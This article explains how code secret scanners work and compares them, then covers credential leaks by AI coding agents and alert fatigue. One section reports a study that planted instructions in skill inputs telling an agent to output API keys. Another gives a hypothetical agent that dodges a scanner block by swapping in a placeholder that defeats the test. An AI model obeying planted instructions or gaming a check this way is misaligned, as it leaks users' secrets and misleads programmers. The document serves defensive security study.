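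In October 2026, GitHub replaced the large language model with a much smaller one and moved to the two-step design. Regular expressions now pick out the candidates, and GitHub's specially trained version of ModernBERT, a compact language model, scores each one based on its type, file path, variable names and surrounding text. GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) says that customers who already received AI password alerts were switched to the new model automatically.

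GitHub trained the model on customer feedback, examples from repositories and invented cases such as test data and public keys. When the developers divided the data, they put examples that shared a repository or a candidate string in the same set, so near-copies could not appear in both training and testing, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code*. The study of fine-tuned models seems to lack this precaution.

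*GitHub’s model for secret detection* (Ozturkler and Fu, 2026) reports that the new model cut the median time for a scan after a push by 86% and its running cost by more than 98%. It also reports an 11.5% rise in "weighted acceptance". The name suggests a measure of how often users accept an alert, which is not a false positive rate.

The extra speed let GitHub add the model to push protection, which did not cover plain passwords in 2024. The feature was still in private preview in October 2026. GitHub plans to charge for these checks, even when they block nothing, while the ordinary AI alerts will remain part of its paid security products.

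### Running time and privacy

Fine-tuned Llama took 0.19 seconds per candidate on one graphics card, while Argus took about 42 seconds and cost 2.3 cents per case. At these rates, checking the 4.4 million alerts from Wang and colleagues' TruffleHog survey one after another would take Llama about ten days. Argus would take almost six years and cost about $100,000.

Code sent to an outside language model may also contain the secret that the scanner is looking for. Rahman and colleagues chose small models partly because a company can run them on its own machines, and many companies don't want to send their code to another firm. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained on real secrets could leak them, and that researchers can't freely share such training data.

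### Errors that are hard to explain

When a regular expression misses a key, a developer can find and fix the faulty character. A trained model outputs only a score. Rahman and colleagues found that their model sometimes produced different results for the same string when the surrounding code changed slightly, and a developer can't prevent that by correcting a single line of the model.

Language models can explain their answers, and GitLab's *GA Release* describes plans to give an explanation and a confidence score for each finding that its AI judges to be a false positive. But a convincing explanation can be about the wrong value. GitHub found that a model asked about one value could instead assess another nearby because the other had a more suspicious name. A reviewer who read only the explanation might not notice the mistake.

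### Real secrets discarded as noise

Like the path exclusions described earlier, some of GitHub's limits on noise can hide real secrets. GitHub's *Copilot secret scanning for generic passwords is generally available* (2024) lists several from the first release. The scanner skipped code files in common programming languages if the path contained "test", "mock" or "spec". It also stopped reporting new alerts in any file where users had marked five as false positives. A developer who hastily dismissed five alerts in one file could therefore hide a sixth that was real.

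Developers also disagree about which error is worse. Rahman and colleagues accept some missed secrets to get fewer false positives, because false alarms reduce developers' trust. GitHub's evaluation team considers a suppressed real credential potentially more serious than an unnecessary alert, so it rejects any change that lowers recall too far, even if it greatly improves precision. GitHub's approach seems safer, because a missed secret can easily go unnoticed.

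Sometimes the labels themselves teach a model to ignore real passwords. Rahman and colleagues praise their model for ignoring this code:

```
if username == "user123" and password == "password":
    print("Login successful")
```

They consider the values too simple to be typical secrets. But this program accepts exactly that name and password, so if it were in use, anyone who read the code could log in. In most files `password` is a placeholder, but this code uses it as a credential.

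## How the methods compare on shared tests

Most of the figures so far come from tests that each team ran on its own data, so they can't show which method is better. Comparing methods requires running several scanners on the same text and judging all their alerts by the same rule. Three studies did this, one in 2023 and two in September 2026. In each, a scanner that did well had also influenced the test itself.

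### How researchers built SecretBench

SecretBench, the labelled collection behind several of the results above, contains 97,479 candidates from 818 public GitHub repositories. Basak, Neil and colleagues (2023), in *SecretBench*, describe how they built it:

1. They searched 2.9 million open-source repositories for 761 patterns, nearly all taken from TruffleHog, and found a match in 2.2 million.
2. They dropped copies, one-person projects, and projects with fewer than 20 commits or none in the past year. About 89,000 repositories remained.
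3. From these, they chose a small set that still covered many kinds of secret. They wanted at least ten repositories for each common pattern and two for each rarer one.
4. They ran TruffleHog and Gitleaks on the full history of the chosen repositories to pick out candidates.
5. Two of the researchers independently judged each candidate by reading it and the code around it.

Of the candidates, 15,084 were labelled as true secrets. More than two-thirds of all candidates were random strings and identifiers such as commit IDs, and fewer than 1% of those were secrets.

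The two judges agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But they never tested whether a credential still worked, so a "true" secret in SecretBench may be a key that its owner revoked years ago. They also asked the programmers behind 200 of the candidates whether the label was right. Of the 56 who answered, 44 fully agreed, 6 disagreed and 6 weren't sure, so some labels are probably wrong.

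The researchers deliberately included rare kinds of secret in SecretBench, so its mix differs from that of ordinary code, and a scanner's precision on it may not carry over to a company's own files. The collection also contains only secrets that TruffleHog or Gitleaks found, so a scanner loses no recall for missing a secret that both of them missed. The makers of CredData, the labelled collection used to test token efficiency, also ran open-source scanners and reviewed the results by hand, according to *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025).

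### Nine scanners in 2023

Basak and colleagues ran five open-source and four commercial scanners on the SecretBench repositories. These are the counts from their results table, with precision and the number of alerts per correct alert calculated from them:

| Scanner | Alerts | Correct alerts | Precision | Alerts read per correct alert | Distinct secrets found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,721 | 1,292 | 75% | 1.3 | 36% |
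| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 21,047 | 46% | 2.2 | 88% |
| Commercial X | 86,607 | 21,674 | 25% | 4.0 | 48% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 32,277 | 19% | 5.2 | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 5,426 | 6% | 17 | 52% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 4,907 | 5% | 19 | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 3,652 | 2% | 50 | 17% |
| Whispers | 416,516 | 2,448 | 0.6% | 170 | 38% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 4,777 | 0.3% | 324 | 67% |

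(Commercial X is a product whose vendor did not want it named. The paper's text gives GitHub's recall as 6%, which matches neither of the two recall figures in its table, 3% and 36%. The paper also rounds SpectralOps' precision to 1%.)

A person reviewing one alert per minute would need about 13 minutes to find ten correct alerts with GitHub's scanner and 54 hours with SpectralOps.

No scanner had both high precision and high recall. Gitleaks came closest, but the list of correct answers had been compiled partly with Gitleaks. GitHub's scanner was the most precise but missed most of the secrets. At the time, only 66 companies had joined the programme through which GitHub learns the formats of their keys.

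Many of the correct alerts are repeats. ggshield raised 32,277 correct alerts but found only 2,068 distinct secrets. A person would read about 81 ggshield alerts, including false ones, for each distinct secret, compared with about 12 for Gitleaks.

The scanners print the same secret in different ways, so the researchers counted an alert as correct if its text was similar enough to a true secret in SecretBench. They checked 100 strings per scanner by hand and found this rule was right 97% of the time. A 3% error rate is low enough for GitHub's scanner or Gitleaks, but it is several times the measured precision of Whispers and SpectralOps, so the figures of 170 and 324 are very rough.

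The loose matching probably also increased some of the recall figures. GitHub's scanner produced 1,292 correct alerts but is listed as finding 1,606 distinct secrets, so some alerts must have matched more than one secret. If each correct alert had counted for at most one secret, GitHub's recall would have been at most 29%.

Some of the false positives may have been real secrets. If ggshield found a key that both TruffleHog and Gitleaks had missed, the key wasn't in SecretBench, so the alert counted as a false positive. Commercial X can read images and scanned documents, and any secret it found there would probably have counted as a false positive too.

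The results for Commercial X and SpectralOps, the two scanners that use machine learning, show that machine learning does not guarantee few false alarms. The researchers had no version of either product without machine learning, so they could not determine whether it caused the false alarms. They also tested only one of SpectralOps's three scanning modes, the one its vendor recommended.

Which scanner missed the fewest secrets depended on the kind of secret. TruffleHog found 98% of the distinct database and server addresses and Gitleaks found 41%, but Gitleaks found 85% of the passwords and TruffleHog found only 17%. With only 66 distinct addresses and 60 passwords, these percentages are uncertain, but the gaps are large. Running a second scanner also found more secrets. Gitleaks found 632 that TruffleHog and SpectralOps both missed, and TruffleHog found 334 that the other two missed.

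All these results are for products as they were in early 2023. GitHub has since added and then replaced its AI password detector, and GitGuardian now filters its scanner's generic alerts with machine learning. The old percentages are therefore a poor basis for choosing between current versions.

### 194 credentials in live web applications

*Secrets That Survive Everything* compared scanners on the JavaScript code that 113 web applications sent to their visitors. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7 read the files and listed the credentials, without seeing any scanner's results. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, agreed with 207 of its 247 candidates. A person then reviewed the list and added 27 credentials that Claude had missed. The final list had 194. The results for six of the nine scanners were:

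| Scanner | Correct alerts | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 151 | 24 | 86% | 78% |
| TruffleHog | 71 | 8 | 90% | 37% |
| SecretFinder | 63 | 1,402 | 4% | 32% |
| JSluice | 62 | 89 | 41% | 32% |
| Titus | 40 | 11 | 78% | 21% |
| Nuclei | 7 | 0 | 100% | 4% |

The other three scanners found 12 credentials or fewer.

TruffleHog and SecretFinder found similar numbers of credentials, but SecretFinder raised 23 alerts for each correct one, while TruffleHog raised 1.1. SecretFinder's generic patterns matched file fingerprints, build numbers and constants from web frameworks, which are common in finished web code. The paper attributes TruffleHog's low number of false alerts partly to its entropy checks and live verification.

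SecretSifter's lead is much less certain. Its developer, Gorijala, ran the test on applications that all belonged to one organization. In a November 2026 follow-up, *SecretSifter*, Gorijala acknowledges developing several of the scanner's detection categories with knowledge of the credentials this organization used. Two of these categories, keys for Microsoft's Azure API gateway and encrypted settings stored next to their own decryption key, account for 91 of the 194 credentials. SecretSifter found all 91, and TruffleHog found none.

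Gorijala tried to offset this advantage by giving six extra rules for the organization's most common credentials to the four rival scanners that accept such rules (TruffleHog, SecretFinder, JSluice and Titus). One rule matches any string of 32 hexadecimal characters, the form of the gateway keys, yet none of the four scanners found any of the 54 keys. The November paper gives the same counts for the rivals but describes them as results without the extra rules. It reports that with those rules, the best rivals did about as well as SecretSifter on unencrypted text.

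It is therefore unclear which settings produced the rivals' figures. If the extra rules were on, the rule for 32-character strings may also have caused some of SecretFinder's 1,402 false positives, because it would match many file fingerprints.

SecretSifter's own figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports 151 correct detections for SecretSifter overall, but 189 in its breakdown by credential type. It explains that some credentials carry more than one type label. But the numbers of credentials of each type add up to exactly 194, the size of the whole list, so none can have been counted twice. The breakdown also contradicts the paper's main finding, that all nine scanners missed the same 27 credentials, because it leaves SecretSifter with only five misses. SecretSifter's true recall on this list could be well above 78%.

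### Constructed tests and real code

The false alerts that Mishra counted for GitHub Autopilot, Gitleaks and TruffleHog show how much the choice of text matters. The test set had 700 harmless lines, of which 500 came from Autopilot's own code and 200 were made-up strings that resembled credentials. Side by side with the counts from real code, the results were:

| Text | Autopilot | Gitleaks | TruffleHog |
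|---|---|---|---|
| 700-line test set | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Four real projects | 10 | 61 | 68 |
| The same without Autopilot's repository | 10 | 12 | 27 |

Autopilot had the most false alerts on the test set and the fewest on real code. Excluding Autopilot's own repository, its lead over Gitleaks on real code shrinks to two alerts, which could easily be chance.

The real-code counts include every alert as a false positive, on the assumption that published code of this kind contains no live credentials. All four projects are mainly in Python, and the paper makes no claim about false positives in other code.

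The paper also avoids ranking the scanners by how many secrets they find. In a test of 400 generated credentials, 40 of each of ten types, Autopilot found all of them, Gitleaks 80% and TruffleHog 60%. But each scanner found either all 40 credentials of a type or none, so testing 40 gave no more information than testing one, and the comparison effectively has only ten results per scanner.

Ten results are too few. Autopilot found four types that TruffleHog missed, and TruffleHog found none that Autopilot missed. If the two were equally good, each of those four types would be as likely to favour one scanner as the other. The chance that all four would favour the same one is:

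```
2 × (1/2)^4 = 12.5%
```

Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%, which would take at least six such types. Testing thousands more credentials of the same ten types would not help.

The raw recall figures also depend on how the tester makes the credentials. In one version of the test, the JSON Web Tokens (JWTs) consisted of random characters in the right places. Gitleaks rejected them because it checks a JWT's internal structure. Its recall rose from 80% to 90% when the tokens had a valid structure. Autopilot accepted both kinds because it checks only the prefix, the permitted characters and the length. Mishra attributes Autopilot's 17 false alerts to the same shallow rules.

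TruffleHog was at a disadvantage because each file contained a single credential. It looks for an Amazon key ID together with its secret key and reported nothing when the ID appeared alone. In a separate test, its detection rate rose from 67% for credentials on their own to 83% when each had its companion, and to 100% when a file held several credentials. The rate was 83% in a realistic settings file. TruffleHog also ran without live verification throughout the study, so it might have raised fewer false alerts in normal use.

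### The four approaches side by side

Most scanners combine several of these methods, so the table describes what each adds on its own:

| Approach | What it tests | Typical false positives | Typical misses | Secrets covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | Whether a string and the text around it fit a pattern | Placeholders, test keys, identifiers of the same form | Changed key formats, unexpected surroundings, passwords without a telltale name | Known formats, and others with a keyword nearby | Little computing, regular rule updates |
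| Entropy | How evenly a string's characters are spread | Commit IDs, file fingerprints, random identifiers | Short passwords, passphrases | Long, random-looking strings | Almost none |
| Checksums and live verification | Whether a token is well formed, and whether a service accepts it | Checksums: revoked tokens and well-formed examples. Live tests: bait keys, servers that accept anything | Real secrets that have no test or that the scanner can't reach | Only types with a checksum or a working test | Checksums: almost none. Live tests: network requests and constant maintenance |
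| Machine learning | Whether a string and its context resemble labelled secrets | Harmless values with suspicious names or surroundings | Secrets that look like examples, or that an earlier filter dropped | Potentially any type, including passwords | Training data and more computing |

The effect of live verification is the best-measured contrast, because Basak and colleagues changed only that setting in TruffleHog and used the same repositories. Verification greatly increased precision but removed some correct alerts, as described earlier. Both effects should appear to some degree wherever a scanner hides alerts it can't verify.

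The CredData test described earlier also provides direct evidence that entropy alone is a poor filter, since adding a simple word filter removed most of entropy's false positives. However, this evidence comes from the maker of a rival filter.

For machine learning, OpenAI measured how much its Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal data and secrets in text, depends on context. The test used short invented sentences in which a phrase identified the secret, as "my password is" would:

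| Position of the phrase | Recall for secrets | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Before the secret | 71% | 99% |
| After the secret | 42% | 100% |
| No phrase | 36% | 100% |

Without the phrase, the model missed almost two-thirds of the secrets. This fits the idea that such models classify a string largely by its surrounding text, although the sentences were much simpler than real code or logs.

Even results on the same collection may not be comparable. On CredData, OpenAI's Privacy Filter had 75% precision and 96.5% recall. The scanner Betterleaks had about 91% precision and about 87% recall, according to its maintainer. But OpenAI counted tokens on one part of the collection, while the Betterleaks maintainer counted whole secrets. When OpenAI required the exact start and end of each secret, Privacy Filter's F1 score fell from 0.84 to 0.62.

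None of these studies ran all four approaches on the same text, so whether a current language model makes fewer errors than live verification remains unmeasured. The table's entries on coverage and on what checksums let through are based on how the methods work, not on these comparisons.

The evidence on speed is mixed. Basak and colleagues timed whole products on 15 repositories. TruffleHog took 9 minutes, Gitleaks 46 minutes and ggshield almost four hours, but ggshield sent its text to GitGuardian's servers, so the times don't isolate the effect of the detection method. The times for language models, from 0.19 to 42 seconds per candidate, come from separate studies on different machines. The range is so wide that the choice of model probably affects running time more than the choice of machine.

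## Secret detection inside an agent's work

The scanners in these comparisons read finished text, such as files, commit histories and web pages. A scanner that monitors an agent checks text in transit, such as a command about to run or an output the AI model is about to receive, and it has to decide within seconds, usually without human review. Its task is also harder because an agent often needs a password to do its job, whereas a live password in public code is always a leak. The scanner therefore has to determine whether the password is going somewhere it shouldn't.

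### One password in one session

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why last month's invoices are missing. The agent might handle the database password like this:

1. It opens `.env`, a file in which many projects keep their settings, and finds the line `DB_PASSWORD=otter-Tram-62`.
2. The file's contents become part of the model's context, the text that the model works from. Unless the model runs on the programmer's own machine, the company that runs it now has the password too.
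3. The agent runs a test script that prints all its settings, and saves the output in `debug.log`.
4. It queries the database with `PGPASSWORD=otter-Tram-62 psql -h db.example.com`.
5. It commits its changes, including `debug.log`.

A scanner can check at each of these steps, but the later it checks, the less it can prevent:

| Step | Where a scanner can check | What happens if it catches the password |
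|---|---|---|
| File read | Just before the agent opens the file | The model never receives the password |
| Context | Between the agent and the model's provider | The scanner can remove the password from the request |
| Log | On the output, before the model receives it | The output stays out of the context, but the password is still in the log file |
| Command | Just before the command runs | The command stops, even if the programmer wanted it |
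| Commit | Before the commit or at the push | The password stays off the shared server, but the provider already has it |

A repository scanner covers only the last row, and any text scanner can miss secrets in images that an agent publishes. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organizations published on GitHub, many of them screenshots that coding agents had attached to their work.

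An alert on the command in step 4 would correctly identify a password, but it would be a false alarm because the command sends the password to the database it belongs to.

### Leaks in agent skills

The largest study of such leaks concerns "skills", add-on packages that combine written instructions for an agent with scripts for it to run. For *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, researchers took a random tenth of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026 and narrowed them down in stages. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows what precision each stage would have had if it had raised an alert on every skill it kept:

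| Stage | Skills kept | Share that were confirmed leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 17,022 | 3% |
| Text or code contains a credential keyword | 8,679 | 6% |
| Text describes handling a credential or resembles an attack, or code passes one to a risky function | 3,156 | 16% |
| Suspicious behaviour in a test run | 1,427 | 36% |
| Three reviewers confirm a leak | 520 | 100% |

The researchers gave Claude Code fake credentials and had it run each skill six times, three of them on an ordinary task. In the other three runs, the material the skill worked on contained a planted instruction, such as an instruction on a web page to output the API key.

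The reviewers cleared 907 of the 1,427 remaining skills. These skills sent out a credential, but the transfer was disclosed and necessary, as when a weather skill sends its key to the weather service. A scanner that looked only at the string would have flagged all 907.

Of the 520 confirmed skills, 437 leaked through carelessness and 83 were malicious. The careless ones had 1,371 separate faults:

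| Fault | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Printing or logging a credential | 1,007 | 73.5% |
| Writing a credential into the skill's files | 249 | 18.2% |
| Passing a credential in a command or web address | 110 | 8.0% |
| Leaving a credential in temporary files or command history | 5 | 0.4% |

(The paper in places gives the 73.5% as a share of all issues. Including the 337 in malicious skills, it would be 59%.)

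Printing a key while testing a script used to be fairly safe because only the programmer saw the output. But agent software captures the output and adds it to the model's context. One skill for Google's office programs printed its login tokens, so an attacker could have obtained them by asking the agent to show them.

Repository scanners miss these faults because the key is not in the repository. The skill contains only a line like this one:

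```
print(os.environ["API_KEY"])
```

The line prints whatever key the user has stored under that name. A scanner that reads the file finds the variable's name but not the key, which appears only when the script runs. In 397 of the 520 skills, the researchers had to read the instructions and the code together to find the leak. For example, the instructions may tell the agent to pass the user's key to a script, which forwards it to an address that isn't in the instructions.

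The paper reports that 466 of the 520 skills leaked during normal use, but its test runs suggest a lower number. Only 283 leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked at most once in those runs and at least once under attack. The leaks all come from one marketplace, and others may have more or fewer.

### Passwords saved by "don't ask again"

The command in step 4 can leak the password in another way. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command, and one of the answers is "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic, the first such answer creates a file called `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project's folder. Claude Code can save the exact command there, as the AI security company Lakera explains in *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*. For the database query, the entry would look roughly like this:

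```
"allow": [ "Bash(PGPASSWORD=otter-Tram-62 psql -h db.example.com)" ]
```

In November 2026, the security company Apiiro searched public GitHub for this file. It found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret, according to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Claude Code tries to keep the file private by adding it to a list of files that Git ignores. But the list applies only to one user on one computer, so it doesn't protect copies of the project elsewhere, and it has no effect on a file that someone has already committed. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file, which suggests the agent often committed it.

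News reports of Apiiro's findings give different totals. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, counts 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) counts 1,122 in the settings files and another 1,160 elsewhere, which would make 2,282. But 1,122 is the number of files, and they contained 1,379 different secrets. With that correction, the totals agree:

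| Where Apiiro found them | Secrets |
|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 1,379 |
| Only in older versions of that file | 734 |
| Settings files that teams share, and saved agent conversations | 426 |
| Total | 2,539 |

(The 426 is what remains of the total after the first two rows.)

Apiiro also ran two common scanners on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 of them, TruffleHog flagged 643, and neither flagged 215, according to a Japanese report, IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). The scanners therefore overlapped on only 300 files. Running both flagged many more files than running either alone, but still missed 19% of them. The share of secrets they missed could be higher, because a file may contain several.

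*Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a password in a command looks like an ordinary word to these scanners. For example, the generic rule described earlier matches `PGPASSWORD=otter-Tram-62` because the name contains "password", but then drops the value because its entropy is only 3.24. The rule doesn't match `sshpass -p otter-Tram-62`, a common way to log in to a server, because that command has no equals sign and none of the rule's keywords.

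The brackets around the saved command may cause further misses. If a command ends with a key, the closing bracket comes directly after the key. In Mishra's tests, Gitleaks always missed six of nine credential types in that position.

The file grows with each command that the user permanently approves. Cornelißen reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. People who wanted fewer prompts therefore seem to have leaked more secrets, though longer files may also come from bigger projects with more passwords.

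Users had reported the problem to Anthropic in August 2025, and ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* (2026) described it in February. After Apiiro's findings, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, acknowledged that the program had never removed secrets from saved commands and said basic secret scanning was one possible fix. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) describes this as a partial fix at best because of what the two scanners missed. That seems right if the built-in scanner uses similar rules.

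### Matches that nobody has confirmed

A scan of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found 572 matches for API key patterns. As in the hard cases described earlier, some may be examples, revoked keys or repeats. The number of working keys could be anywhere from zero to 572 until someone tests the matches or traces them to their owners.

Apiiro set a higher standard. Of its 1,379 secrets, 636 fit a provider's format and 743 were passwords or tokens that appeared with the address of a public server, as in the database query above. The address makes a placeholder less likely, much as it did for AssetHarvester. But Apiiro did not test any of the credentials, and only one of the owners it notified confirmed that a key worked, so it is unknown whether the others still work.

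Lakera had earlier looked for the same settings file in about 46,500 packages on npm, the JavaScript registry. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), 428 packages contained the file, and 33 files had live credentials. That is about one file in 13, seven times Apiiro's rate. The companies searched different places and may have used different tests, so the gap doesn't show that package authors are more careless.

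### Scanners built into coding agents

GitGuardian's ggshield scans agent sessions for more than 600 types of secret. When it blocks something, it displays the type of secret, whether the secret is valid, and a request to remove it. GitGuardian's hosted service also discards any secret that it has tested and found invalid, so a placeholder or revoked key of a testable type shouldn't interrupt the agent. This doesn't remove false positives of types it can't test. The guide to the hooks gives no error rate. GitGuardian reports a precision of about 99% for its filter, but that figure comes from internal tests and may not hold for agent sessions.

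Scanning can also fail to happen even when nobody has disabled it. According to GitGuardian, if ggshield can't log in or gets no response from GitGuardian's servers, the agent's action goes ahead by default, with a warning that it wasn't scanned. Users can choose to block unscanned actions instead. In some sessions of the coding agent Kiro, the hook doesn't apply and the user gets no warning.

Sonar, which makes code-checking software, offers a similar hook. According to Sonar's *Secrets scanning*, the hook runs before an agent reads or writes a file, blocks access to any file that contains a secret, and tells the agent why. Sonar says the scanning is "intentionally sensitive" because it considers a missed credential much worse than a false alarm. Sonar's *Secrets detection* explains that the hook blocks the agent if it can't scan. During an outage, a ggshield user on default settings therefore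 works without protection, while a Sonar user may be unable to use the agent.

GitHub's block on secrets, described earlier, acts later, on what an agent does through GitHub's connection for AI tools. Writing for GitHub in *Secret protection must scale with software*, Havens (2026) argues that the tools that help people write more software should also do more to protect it. A check installed once in a gateway, a program that relays an agent's requests to outside tools, can cover many users, but it can't inspect commands that the agent runs directly on a user's machine.

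### What a false positive does to the work

The damage from a false positive depends on how the scanner responds to it. Suppose a script prints the build number `9f2c41d07be85a36c1f0e7d2b94a6835`, and the scanner sends the programmer a warning. The programmer takes perhaps half a minute to see that the number isn't a key and close the message, and the agent keeps working meanwhile. The damage is greater if the programmer stops reading such warnings.

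When a scanner blocks a false positive, it interrupts the agent's work. Suppose the agent is writing a test for a program that recognises Stripe keys, and the test uses the dummy value `sk_live_11111111111111`. A scanner with a loose Stripe rule blocks the agent from saving the file and returns an error message saying to remove the secret. The agent may comply by replacing the value with `PLACEHOLDER`. The file then passes the scanner, but the test no longer checks what the programmer asked for. If a scanner blocks whole files, one dummy key can also hide hundreds of harmless lines that the agent needs.

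Redaction can do the most confusing damage, because the agent continues with altered text. Suppose a scanner replaces every string of 40 hexadecimal characters, the form of many old GitHub tokens. The agent has worked out that a recent change made the invoices disappear and lists the latest commits so that it can undo that one:

```
before   3d9f1a7c5e20b84d6f13c97ae8052b4d91f6e3c7  Round invoices to whole cents
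         b07e4c92d15fa8360e7b29d4c1f85a6e03b7d9c2  Skip invoices without a date

after    [REDACTED]  Round invoices to whole cents
         [REDACTED]  Skip invoices without a date
```

To undo the second change, the agent has to give Git the commit's ID, which is now missing. It could ask Git for shortened IDs, which are usually about seven characters long and don't match the rule. It could also refer to the commit by its position in the list, but if it miscounts, it will undo the wrong change. The programmer may never learn that a false positive caused the mistake, because the full ID appears when they run the same command themselves.

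### Why agents' text is hard for generic rules

Agents handle a lot of random-looking text. When an agent installs a package, it often reads or changes a lock file, which records the exact version of every package a project uses. In JavaScript projects, each entry usually includes a fingerprint of the package, often 88 random-looking characters long. An entropy check would flag nearly all of these fingerprints. A rule that requires a keyword would flag fewer, but it would still flag build output such as `cache_key: 9f2c41d07be85a36c1f0e7d2b94a6835`.

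Test fixtures, the made-up data that tests run on, are harder still because programmers often design them to look real. So are the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of each session. Radware's *The New .env* reports that these files increasingly contain live keys, but it also quotes this line, which it saw repeatedly:

```
GEMINI_API_KEY=your_gemini_api_key_here   # ✗ Placeholder
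```

A person can see at once that this is not a key. But its entropy is 3.55, just above the usual threshold of 3.5, so the generic rule described earlier would flag it unless an allowlist excluded it.

Repository scanners often deal with such text by skipping lock files and test folders. An agent's hook can do the same for files, and GitGuardian's *AI hook* lists an option to exclude paths. But agents also see file contents through commands. `git diff`, for example, prints the changes to many files as one block of text, so a scanner that checks this output may have no single path to compare with its list of exclusions. If it skipped the whole output, it would miss any real key in it.

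False positives add up quickly in a long session. At the 0.1% false positive rate used earlier, an agent that reads 50 files with 100 harmless strings each will trigger about five false alerts. The same string may also trigger several alerts, for instance when the agent reads it, edits its line, runs a test that prints it and commits the result.

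## Do false alarms make people stop responding?

Someone has to deal with the false alerts that pile up in an agent's session, and after enough of them that person may stop bothering. The software security specialists Chess and McGraw warned that a high percentage of false positives can lead to 100% false negatives, because people stop using the tool. Basak and colleagues cite this remark in their comparison of secret scanners and call the effect alert fatigue. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

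1. Most alerts about rare events are false.
2. People respond less often to an alarm that is usually false.
3. They also respond less often to that alarm when it is true.
4. So a more sensitive monitor, which detects more real cases but raises more false alarms, can protect less.

The first premise is Axelsson's base-rate argument, and it holds unless the monitor's false positive rate is extremely low. The second and third are claims about how people behave, so they need evidence. The third matters most, because if people ignored only the false alarms, they would save time and lose nothing.

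The conclusion also depends on how much less often people respond to alerts. Suppose 1,000,000 strings contain 100 real secrets. A strict scanner finds 70 of the secrets and raises 100 false alerts, while a sensitive one finds 90 and raises 1,000. If people act on every correct alert, the sensitive scanner protects 20 more secrets. It protects fewer if people act on all 70 of the strict scanner's correct alerts but on fewer than 70 of the sensitive scanner's 90 (about 78%).

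### Ignoring, answering without thought, and switching off

Alert fatigue can show up as several kinds of behaviour, and they do different things to a true alert:

| Behaviour | What happens to a true alert | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the alert | Nobody acts on it, but someone could still find it later | An open alert |
| Answering it without thought | It gets the person's usual answer | A decision that looks like a review |
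| Switching the monitor off | There is no alert | Nothing |

Ignoring can start with habituation, the weakening of a reaction to anything that repeats often. A person can habituate to correct alerts too.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, say that some overloaded operators abandon the display, which researchers call disuse, and others approve whatever the system recommends. Their example is a sailor who watches a submarine's cybersecurity display. Some of its alerts need a repair that the crew can't do at sea, and others come with the installed system and never clear. The sailor learns to close such alerts, and then starts to ignore the whole display. They use this scenario to motivate their design, which they have not yet tested on people.

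When a person overseeing an AI agent says yes to every prompt without thinking, the effect depends on what yes does. If it blocks a command that a scanner flagged, real secrets stay safe, but a lot of harmless work stops. If it lets the agent continue, everything gets through. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this second habit "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

### Matching the response to the alarm's record

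The psychologist Breznitz did the early laboratory work on the cry-wolf effect, the loss of response to a warning after false alarms. In the basic experiment, Breznitz warned people of an electric shock, cancelled the shock, and then warned them again. They showed less fear after the second warning.

People who feel less fear may still act on a danger, so Breznitz also gave people a way to protect themselves. They received three warnings over the three minutes before the shock was due and could act at any point. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz concluded that the timing of the decision might explain how fear and protective action are related, and next used instructions to change how long people had to decide. For a monitor, only the action matters, and a programmer who feels no alarm about a scanner's message may still open the file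 and check.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task that needed both thought and hand control, and interrupted it with cockpit-style alarms. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to this share, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when 25% were true and three-quarters when 75% were true. The other 10% or so answered either all the alarms or none.

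This is good evidence for the second premise. It also suggests that people don't choose their response rate by careful calculation. Suppose alarms are true 75% of the time and a person can't tell which ones. Answering every alarm is the right choice 75% of the time. Answering a random three-quarters of them is right less often:

```
true alarms answered     0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%
false alarms ignored     0.25 × 0.25 =  6.25%
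right choices                          62.5%
```

If people treated the two invented scanners in the same way, the sensitive one would do far worse:

| | Strict scanner | Sensitive scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets found | 70 | 90 |
| False alerts | 100 | 1,000 |
| Precision, and so the response rate | 41% | 8% |
| Secrets that someone acts on | 29 | 7 |

This calculation extrapolates from the result, because 8% is well below the lowest reliability that Bliss and colleagues tested. It also assumes that people are as likely to skip a true alert as a false one. That is reasonable if all they get is a sound or a flashing light, but a programmer can look at the flagged string.

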